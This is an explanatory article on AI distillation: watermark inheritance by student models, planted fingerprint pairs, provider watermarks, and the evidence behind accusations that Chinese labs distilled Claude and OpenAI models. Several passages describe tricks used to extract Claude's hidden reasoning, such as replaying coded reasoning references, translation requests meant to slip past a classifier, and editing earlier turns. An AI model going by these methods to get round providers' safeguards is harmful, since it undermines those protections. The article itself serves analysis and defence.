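A student model can pick up traces of the watermark without having the key. In marked training text, "big" follows certain words more often than it otherwise would, and the student learns this like any other habit of wording. Many such small habits give the student's own text slightly too many green words. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Tom Sander and colleagues, calls this radioactivity. They found that fine-tuning on marked text leaves a trace detectable with high confidence, while training on unmarked text is hard to detect in the most realistic conditions.

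The student's mark is usually much fainter than the teacher's, so the examiner needs a lot of text. Here is what a green share of 50.8% amounts to when g is 0.5:

| Tokens counted | Green tokens | z | Chance without a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 508 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 5,080 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 50,800 | 5.1 | 1 in 5 million |

A rival may mix a teacher's outputs with plenty of other data, which makes the watermark harder to detect in the student. If a student trained only on marked text had an excess of 8 percentage points, and the excess shrank in proportion to the marked share, a student trained on text that was one-tenth marked would have an excess of 0.8 points. Detecting that smaller excess with the same confidence would take a hundred times as much text. The real relationship may not be proportional, but detection still takes more text as the marked share falls.

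These calculations are wrong if the examiner counts repeated text. Suppose an unrelated model writes 1,000 tokens in which one stock phrase appears 120 times, always with the same token after the same context. The key gives that token the same color every time, with an even chance of green or red. If it is green, and the other 880 tokens split evenly, the total is 560 green tokens and z is again 3.8. But the whole excess comes from one chance assignment that the examiner counted 120 times. If the examiner counts each context only once, 441 of 881 tokens are green and z falls to almost zero.

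Repetition causes a second error when the examiner prompts the suspect model with marked text. Any model tends to repeat phrases from its prompt, so even an unrelated one would copy some green tokens. Counting only the first appearance of each context also prevents this error.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) explains how the test depends on access to the student. If its weights are public, as Kimi's are, the examiner can run it on many contexts and measure the total probability it gives to the green tokens after each one. With a model like Composer 2, the examiner can only collect one token per context and count the green ones. Both tests are valid, but the second is noisier and needs more contexts. The provider rarely knows exactly which replies the student trained on, so the researchers mostly tested students on fresh text of the same kind.

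They also used a more cautious formula for the p-value:

p = exp( −2n(s − g)² ),

where n is the number of distinct contexts and s is the observed green share, or the average green probability. For a share of 50.8% over 100,000 contexts, this gives about 1 in 360,000 instead of 1 in 5 million. The advantage is that the formula needs no assumption about how the individual results vary, beyond their being independent and between 0 and 1.

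Some watermarks pass to a student model more readily than others. A student can learn a watermark's pattern only for contexts that recur in its training text. If the green list depends on one preceding token, every common word provides thousands of examples. If it depends on four, a particular sequence may appear only once in the training set. Watermarks that distort the text less are also harder to learn and require more training text.

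A detected mark shows that the teacher's text reached the student. Like a resemblance between replies, it can't show whether the student's developer requested that text or found it on the web. A provider could help distinguish the two by marking its replies to suspected accounts with a separate key. Little text marked with that key should reach the public web, so finding its trace in a student would point to those accounts, or to someone who passed their data on.

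### Choosing text for its effect on a student

In a green-list watermark, every green token gets the same bonus, whether or not a student would learn from it. Two newer methods instead use a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student, to predict how training on each possible token would affect the student.

Yash Savani and colleagues proposed the first, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. Its purpose is to make the teacher's outputs bad training data. For every token t that the teacher might write next, the method computes

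Δ_t = ⟨ ∇ log q_t , ∇ L ⟩,

where q_t is the proxy's probability for the token and L is the proxy's error on some task. The first term is the direction in which training on the token would move the proxy's weights. The second is the direction that increases its error fastest. When the two point the same way, training on the token would make the proxy worse, so the software makes the teacher more likely to write it. Ideally, a person reading the reply would notice little, while a student trained on thousands of such replies would learn less or even get worse.

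Xu and colleagues kept this calculation but replaced the proxy's error with its total probability of writing green tokens. Instead of harming the student, the method aims to leave the strongest possible mark in it. The exact calculation would need a separate pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary. They simplified it by assuming that all directions in the space of token scores matter about equally, which is strictly true only if training changes nothing but the proxy's last layer. That leaves

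Δ_t = q_t (1 − L) for a green token, and Δ_t = −q_t L for a red one,

where L is now the total probability of all the green tokens. Suppose L is 0.6, and the proxy gives 50% to "big" (green), 30% to "large" (red) and 1% to "gargantuan" (green). The adjustments are then +0.20, −0.18 and +0.004. The older method would have given "big" and "gargantuan" the same bonus. The new one leaves the odd word almost alone, because a student would be unlikely to make a habit of it.

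The researchers used a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for mathematics and dialogue. The proxy was a Qwen model, and the students, with 3 billion weights, were either that same model or a Llama model. The Llama student tested whether a mark designed with one model in mind also passes to another. With both kinds of student, the new method left a stronger mark than the green list for the same loss of quality. The tests covered 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, 8,192 conversation prompts and 674 programming problems.

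The improvement is real but modest in absolute terms. In the researchers' highlighted example, with the teacher's accuracy in mathematics held equal, the p-value falls from 0.09 to 0.01. A provider that screened a hundred unrelated models at that level could expect up to one false match. Marking the text more strongly lowers the p-value, but it can also worsen the answers that the provider's customers receive. When the researchers tested students trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked outputs, they chose settings at which the teacher solved only 52% of grade-school mathematics problems with the new method and 47% with the green list. Even at these settings, both marks became weak when marked outputs made up only a small part of the training text.

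Not detecting a watermark doesn't clear a suspected model either. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a student model can gain a teacher's capabilities without keeping the teacher's watermark.

Xu and colleagues expect providers to protect quality for ordinary users by altering only the replies to accounts they suspect of distillation. Three US agencies have also suggested this, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Any loss of quality would then also affect customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are distilling, and its detection system flags 90 of them along with 1% of the honest accounts, or 999. About eleven in twelve of the accounts receiving altered replies would belong to honest customers, who would probably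 not know that anything had changed.

The purpose of the alteration matters to those customers. A fingerprint can consist of harmless choices between synonyms, at least at low strength. Antidistillation sampling is meant to damage what a student model learns, and it is hard to see how text could reliably do that without sometimes misleading people who are trying to learn from it. It also provides no evidence of copying, because if a rival's next model is weak, nobody can tell whether the altered replies were the reason.

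### Secret prompts and replies

Developers can also plant a mark in a model's weights. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simple method. Before releasing a model, the developer briefly fine-tunes it to give a specific strange reply to a specific strange prompt, and keeps the pair secret. If another company later sells a suspiciously similar model, the developer sends it the prompt and checks for the planted reply. The test needs only the model's reply, so it would work on a model like Composer 2. If Moonshot had planted such pairs in Kimi K2.5, a few requests might have settled whether Composer 2 was built on it, which users had to infer from a model name.

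These pairs can survive ordinary fine-tuning because it mostly changes how a model handles the kind of text it is fine-tuned on. A prompt made of unlikely tokens will almost never appear in that text, so the training does little to change the secret reply. The *Altair-Nidhogg* measurements fit this explanation, since most of the weights for individual tokens didn't change. Cursor's much longer training of Composer 2 would be a harder test.

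A planted pair would not normally reveal distillation, because a student trains on the teacher's replies to prompts chosen by the student's developer, who doesn't know the secret prompt. Planted pairs are therefore a test for reused weights, while inherited watermarks can be used to test whether a model was trained on another model's outputs.

An unrelated model could give the secret reply by chance, but the developer can make this as unlikely as they want. Suppose the developer draws each reply at random from a list of 1,000 words. Whatever an unrelated model tends to say, its chance of matching one draw is at most 1 in 1,000, and its chance of matching three separate draws is at most one in a billion. This calculation holds only if the draws are random. If the developer instead picks replies that seem natural for the prompts, other models may give the same replies.

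Deliberate false claims are a more serious danger. Anyone can send strange prompts to a competitor's model, record the replies, and claim to have planted those pairs years ago. A developer can guard against this suspicion by publishing a hash of the full list of pairs before releasing the model. The hash reveals nothing useful about the list, but when the developer later discloses the pairs, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the list hasn't changed. The hash's publication date matters as much as whether it matches, because a list made after the suspect model came out proves nothing. The developer should also fix the rule for choosing replies in advance, for instance by using a hash of each prompt to select its reply, so that nobody has to trust that the replies were drawn at random.

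Watermark keys need the same precaution. A company that tested 10,000 keys against a rival's unrelated model would expect one of them to give a p-value of about 0.0001 by chance. If it then presented that key as the one it had always used, the result would look convincing. The p-value is valid only if the company committed to the key before the rival trained its model.

The planted pairs also have to stay secret, which makes the test awkward to use in public. Sending a planted prompt to a competitor's service reveals it to the competitor, so a developer needs enough pairs to use a few at a time. To prove the result to a sceptical outsider, the developer has to disclose the pairs or let someone both sides trust hold them and run the test. A watermark key is harder to replace because it covers all the text the provider has already marked, and someone who obtained the key could forge the provider's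 mark.

### What large providers mark today

Several large providers now watermark the text their models write, mainly because EU rules that took effect in August 2026 require them to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine. These watermarks are meant to show whether an AI system wrote a passage. None of these providers appears to have disclosed a watermark suitable for proving distillation.

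Claude has the broadest known watermark coverage. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, worldwide, including when customers use Claude through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, according to the Chinese news report *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026).

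SynthID-Text changes how each token is chosen, rather than adding a bonus to a list of tokens. In its simplest form, the software draws two candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities. A secret key and the preceding tokens assign every token a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and ties are settled at random. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance, and only "grey" has a 1, then "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its chance becomes 75%. After other words, the values will favour "overcast", and the two words stay equally common over many contexts. The full version uses more candidates and runs several rounds, each with a different key. The detector averages the values of a text's tokens. This average is about 0.5 without a watermark and higher with one.

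A student could still inherit this mark, because with a fixed key the preference after a given run of words stays the same. How well the student would learn it depends on how many preceding tokens the calculation uses and how often the keys change. Anthropic has disclosed neither, and its two explanations of the watermark do not mention distillation.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), an outside audit conducted without the watermark's key, offers a few clues about whether Claude's output is watermarked. The test asked a model to complete a sentence with one of four fruits after a forty-digit number, changing only the last digit between requests. A watermark tied to the preceding tokens should make the most common answer depend on that digit in the same way however the sentence begins. With Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had said was watermarked, the most common answer's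 share varied by up to 57 percentage points between digits, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked.

The size of that shift is weak evidence, since a Qwen model with no watermark moved by 59 points on the same kind of prompt. Fable also refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed one of the unmarked models, Sonnet 5, as watermarked. On identical prompts, its shift grew from 12 points to 47, without any refusals, and followed nearly the same pattern across the digits as Fable's. The other model, Haiku 4.5, still showed almost no shift, although Anthropic had listed it too. The most likely explanation is that several Claude models share keys that stay the same for weeks. A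 student model would need that consistency to learn the watermark. But the difficulty of the audit also shows how much outsiders depend on Anthropic to test whether a student inherited it.

OpenAI began introducing its own watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. The watermark is on by default for ChatGPT and the coding product Codex in the EU, but companies that use OpenAI's models through the API (the connection for other companies' software) choose whether to turn it on. A company that wants training data through the API would have no reason to do so. 樊 reports that for text about psychology, in favourable conditions and with a target of 1% false positives, OpenAI's detector finds the watermark in about 95% of 400-token passages and 80% of 200-token passages.

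Those rates apply to text written by an OpenAI model, and the watermark would be much fainter in a student model's text. With the green list, an excess of 0.8 percentage points over 400 tokens gives a z-score of only 0.3, so a detector that judges one passage at a time would miss it. The examiner would have to pool the counts from very many passages, which requires the key or the provider's help. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their text detectors to approved organisations.

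Both companies' watermarks are also weakest in some of the text that rivals most want. Anthropic explains that code usually carries less of the mark because a different token often breaks the program, though the model has more freedom in comments. A company that distils Claude to improve a coding model would therefore collect a fainter mark than one that distils Claude's essays.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a watermark that could serve both purposes. The mark is meant to identify a model's text and to leave a detectable trace in students trained on that text, and the paper reports better detection of marked text than with SynthID-Text. It is not publicly known whether any company uses the method in a product. A provider trying to catch distillers would have good reason to keep its mark secret until it had a case to bring, so the lack of any announcement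 is only weak evidence that no such marks are in use.

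## What AI companies' access records show about copied outputs

Most public accusations of distillation rest on records that providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep of who used their services. These records can be good evidence that a company collected a model's outputs, but they are usually weaker evidence of what the company did next, because the provider cannot see how a reply is used after sending it.

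### From a request to a named laboratory

The provider records the account, network address and time of every request, along with technical details about the software that sent it (the request metadata). The provider also has the account's payment details and, unless it has agreed to store nothing, the text of the request and the reply.

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so Chinese companies that want it go through resellers known as transfer stations, which open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. In February 2026 Anthropic described one reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Fortune (2026) explains that such networks also spread requests over several cloud companies, so no single company sees all the traffic.

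An investigator therefore starts by working out which accounts belong together. The accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, as if one program were dividing the work among them. In a joint 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) suggest further signs, such as a subscription used far more than expected for its price, or a new account that immediately runs at its limit.

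The investigator then has to judge what the requests were for. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is not suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. The pattern is still ambiguous, because a business that sells data analysis might also send Claude the same instructions all day, but such a business is unlikely to need hundreds of fake accounts.

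Requests for hidden reasoning are stronger evidence of copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a fixed instruction that Alibaba added to its requests, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Another company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, then used the tricks that worked in a larger campaign. Few people other than security researchers would have a legitimate reason to try so many.

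To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. For MiniMax, another Chinese developer, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. It also noticed that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The staff profiles are much better evidence than the quick switch, because many ordinary customers also switch quickly.

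Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in these attributions and that other companies saw some of the same actors. But it gives no error rate, and outsiders can't calculate one the way they can for a comparison of weights. Shared resellers are an obvious source of mistakes, because some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore has to attribute individual requests rather than whole accounts.

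### Counting the exchanges

In February, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 accounts in all. OpenAI told a US congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access limits, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Microsoft's security researchers noticed people apparently linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare.

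The numbers then grew quickly. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, described a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June. It accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. In September Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
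|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. DeepSeek's July figure is also about 80 times its February one, which is a reason to reconsider the claim that its requests were too few to matter.

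The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together. The letter covers the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June, with an average of 640,000 exchanges a day. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at most 28.8 million of the later 151 million exchanges came from the overlap. At least 122 million then came in the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or about 2.2 million a day. This is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports, and would mean that Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after the letter. But Anthropic may have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba by September, in which case the growth was smaller and the June figure was too low.

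Ordinary use can also produce large counts. Suppose a lab tests Claude on 500 software faults, and Claude takes 100 steps to repair each one. Each step is a separate exchange, so one run of the test produces 50,000 exchanges, and three runs would match DeepSeek's February total. Google's 100,000 queries would be enough to ask every question in a 14,000-question exam about seven times. But Alibaba's total would take 3,000 runs of the software test, or 33 a day for three months, and few companies need to evaluate a competitor's model that often.

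Programming is a better innocent explanation for Alibaba's volume. On the peak day, its requests came from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to 850 exchanges per account. One busy programmer with an AI coding tool could reach that. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to develop its own software, but doesn't say how much of the total this accounts for. Such use would still break Anthropic's rules on access from China, but it wouldn't be distillation. The instruction to write out the reasoning is therefore much better evidence that Alibaba was distilling Claude than the total of 151 million exchanges.

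### Claude under another company's name

Some of the requests that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot were questions that Moonshot's own customers had asked Kimi. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently passed these questions to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over ten days, it relayed almost 300,000 requests this way, most of them to Claude Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so a typical account would not have looked unusual.

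In these cases the displayed model never had the capability. If Anthropic had blocked the relay, Moonshot's customers would have lost Claude's abilities the same day. In distillation, by contrast, the student model keeps what it has learned even if the provider later blocks the developer.

Relaying can also mislead people who measure capabilities. If a company's own model solves 50% of a set of problems, Claude solves 80%, and the company relays a third of its requests to Claude, a tester will measure 60%. A tester who compares the wording of the replies will also find that the model resembles Claude, and may wrongly conclude that it learned to write like Claude. Testers can avoid both errors by running Kimi's public weights on other computers. Relaying also can't explain Composer 2's behavior, because Cursor built it from those weights.

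The two practices can be combined, though. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges and extracted training data from them. The method used a feature meant to protect Claude's reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference instead of its full reasoning, and a customer's software can send the reference back so that Claude can continue its work. Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

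Anthropic similarly alleges that DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs that the customer was using certain coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and relayed some of those customers' requests to Opus. Xiaomi instead appears to have answered customers with its own model and later replayed their conversations through Claude to make training data.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows what Moonshot's customers saw, but it could have learned this from ordinary access records. Each new request in a conversation normally includes all the earlier messages. If a request contains Claude's last answer followed by a person's reaction to it, that person has evidently read the answer. If the earlier answers came from another model, someone is probably replaying an old conversation.

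This also affected the customers, because their data went to a US company without their knowledge, as far as Anthropic can tell. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek relayed a request that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Customers like these could check part of Anthropic's account against their own records, but are unlikely to do so publicly.

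### From collecting outputs to training on them

Anthropic states as fact that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Access records normally can't establish that outputs were used for training, because a company may collect them and find them useless, or use them only to compare models.

Anthropic may have better evidence than usual because several of the accused companies also used Claude for programming. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and start and monitor its training runs. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a training script has to show it the script, which may include the names of the training data and the model being trained. Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure, so its requests may have been just as revealing. But Anthropic hasn't published such scripts, and outsiders can't tell which of its claims about training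 are based on them and which it inferred from the pattern of requests.

Even when a company has trained on Claude's outputs, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to the amount of training data. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China). Zhipu used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already captured. It also had Claude grade other models' answers and filter training data, so one finished training example may have taken several exchanges.

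The records can also miss copying altogether. Resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and SenseTime bought some of these for its training data. Anthropic would have seen only the original customers' requests. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to harvest conversations, which seems likely, though companies also resell popular models for profit.

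None of these records measure how much the training improved the companies' models. Anthropic instead cites its own experiments, in which student models improved substantially after training on fewer exchanges than these companies collected. A benefit to these companies is therefore plausible, but the experiments give little indication of its size.

### The White House and the security agencies

The US government made a much more specific claim in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the company said came close to Fable's performance, according to the intellectual property association IIPLA. The three agencies repeated the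 accusation in their 8 September advisory, saying that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

Moonshot had little time to train K3 on Fable 5's outputs. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, disabled it three days later because of US export restrictions, and restored it on 1 July. When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, Fable had been publicly available for about 18 days in total. Pretraining a model of K3's size takes far longer, so Fable could have contributed only to the last stages of training. That is still possible, because fine-tuning on reasoning traces can be quick.

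A bigger problem is that Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim. According to that report, only one distillation case involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. Its description of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus but not Fable. In the report, Zhipu is the company that targeted Fable, but it gave up because of the model's safeguards and switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model. The agencies may have evidence from cloud companies or intelligence work that Anthropic lacks or can't publish, but they haven't shown it.

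The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic's September list includes all of these except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap is only partly independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

For each company, the agencies list the US models it allegedly distilled, but some of the details are doubtful. They say DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period had ended, and DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later models that DeepSeek released under similar names. Moonshot's list includes an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, and it counts one of Google's image models twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana.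 These problems don't show that the main accusation is false, but they are a reason not to treat the lists as a precise record of which models were used to train which.

The agencies also conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. The scale shows that the companies thought the outputs worth collecting, but not how much their models depend on them.

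The agencies are more careful about the Chinese state's role, saying that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that this alleges the government knew about the activity, not that it directed it. CyberScoop's paraphrase, that China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice, goes further than the advisory.

### Replies from China

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment in September. Alibaba hadn't immediately responded to Freifeld in June, and Moonshot hadn't publicly replied to the July accusation when IIPLA reported on it. Their silence is weak evidence, since a company facing possible sanctions has good reason to say nothing whether or not it is guilty.

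Chinese officials have responded on the companies' behalf. In July an embassy spokesman called the accusation against Moonshot "completely baseless", according to the Thai news site Thairath. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, said that the US had no evidence and was applying a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after US ones to depend on them. That argument is reasonable for Fable and K3 but weaker for the older Opus models, which had been available for longer.

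In its 9 September reply to the advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a common, neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chen and Li's newspaper, the state-owned Global Times, objected that the advisory offered no evidence. This is largely true of the published text, which describes methods and lists models but includes no records that a reader could check.

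Some evidence supports the charge of a double standard. Thinking Machines Lab reportedly trained Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5. Fortune reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. But Anthropic's records could be accurate even if its own conduct had been worse than Moonshot's.

Anthropic's interests are a better reason for caution. It competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February post it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. Its June letter reached the senators shortly before a hearing on AI. Anthropic also holds the raw data, and after the February accusations, the certification company AI CERTs noted that no independent forensic report had verified them.

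Anthropic probably did not invent the traffic, since OpenAI and Google reported similar attacks and Anthropic shares its technical evidence with companies that could contradict it. It is more likely to be wrong about which requests count as distillation, and such errors could change the totals a great deal. An outside auditor could estimate how often Anthropic misclassified requests by checking a random sample of them, without publishing any customer's data.

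### Anthropic's defences and their cost

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that early evidence suggested its new defences had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by around 90 to 99% (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillers can still train on Claude's final answers and the summaries of its reasoning.

许 describes the defences in detail. Recently created API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation with Anthropic's newest models, a common trick for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the stored reasoning, which should prevent others from replaying it. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. Accounts that keep trying face tighter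 limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of them, some less than two hours after they began.

The range is wide, because a fall of 90% leaves ten times as much data as a fall of 99%. Even a 99% fall might leave plenty, since 1% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to detect. And when Zhipu gave up on Fable, it switched to a competitor's model, so a fall at Anthropic may partly reflect extraction that moved to other companies.

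Anthropic says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still mean up to 100,000 errors in every 100 million. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so that distillers can't keep trying for free. Honest customers therefore pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. Some developers have also had to rewrite software that relied on editing earlier messages.

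Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of paid requests from distillers. This makes its accusations somewhat more credible, because calling ordinary customers distillers to make a political point would mean turning away their money. It also means that Anthropic earned money from distillers until it detected them.

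## How much distillation contributed to DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Chinese companies evidently collected a great deal of text from US models, but how much that text improved their own models is much harder to establish. Outsiders know most about DeepSeek, which has published the weights of its main models and an unusually detailed account of how it made them. It released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, in January 2025. R1 seemed to rival US reasoning models at a tiny cost, and US share prices plunged. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the press reported that month that OpenAI's researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI's outputs.

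### What DeepSeek denies

According to Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had tricked OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning traces. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as telling Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation.

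DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In a longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they said they had pretrained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. But the researchers said they had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of pretraining, when developers often use their best material.

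One of these denials covers reasoning examples and the other covers pretraining. Neither covers the examples of ordinary conversation and writing that DeepSeek had prepared for fine-tuning V3, which R1 also learned from. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote that material. That may well be true, but DeepSeek hasn't published the data. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic of the *Nature* paper objects to this lack of openness about training data.

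### A model trained without a teacher

The best evidence for DeepSeek's account is an experimental model called R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from V3's base model and gave it no worked examples. They gave it questions with checkable answers, collected 16 attempts at each, and rewarded attempts that reached the right answer in the right format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

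R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English in the middle of an answer. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 separately from the same base. It took several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had V3 and human annotators tidy them, and used them for a first round of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning followed, then a second round of fine-tuning that included the V3 material, then more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

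| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After second fine-tuning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (everyday requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

A teacher could have added little in mathematics, because R1-Zero was already within two points of the finished model. A teacher could have contributed much more to the gains in the other two rows. The code-editing score rose by 19 points in the second round of fine-tuning, and text from any teacher could have contributed to that. The last jump in AlpacaEval came from reinforcement learning, with a scorer that DeepSeek says it built from V3's own judgments.

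The accusations against DeepSeek have changed. In their 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse it of targeting reasoning, but most of the specific skills they list are in areas such as legal work, creative writing, question answering and acting as an assistant, and mathematics is not listed. R1-Zero is good evidence against the claim that R1 needed OpenAI's reasoning traces, but it is little help in judging whether DeepSeek used a US model's text to teach R1 to write.

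Anyone can download R1-Zero and test its score, but nobody outside DeepSeek can verify that the company trained it without a teacher model. Other laboratories have got similar results with the same method. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that these attempts suggest DeepSeek's method is probably good enough without OpenAI's examples, though he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used any. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

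R1-Zero's results also depended on V3's base model. Reinforcement learning of this kind works when the right answer is already among the model's more likely outputs, as the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. V3's base model may have met that condition partly because its training data included web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI's models contributed to R1 even on DeepSeek's own account, as they would to any other developer's model trained on the same pages.

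### Evidence that fits both accounts

A piece of evidence helps to settle the dispute only if one account makes it more likely than the other does. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds after = odds before × P(E | D) / P(E | N),

where E is the evidence, D is the hypothesis that DeepSeek deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, and N is the hypothesis that it didn't.

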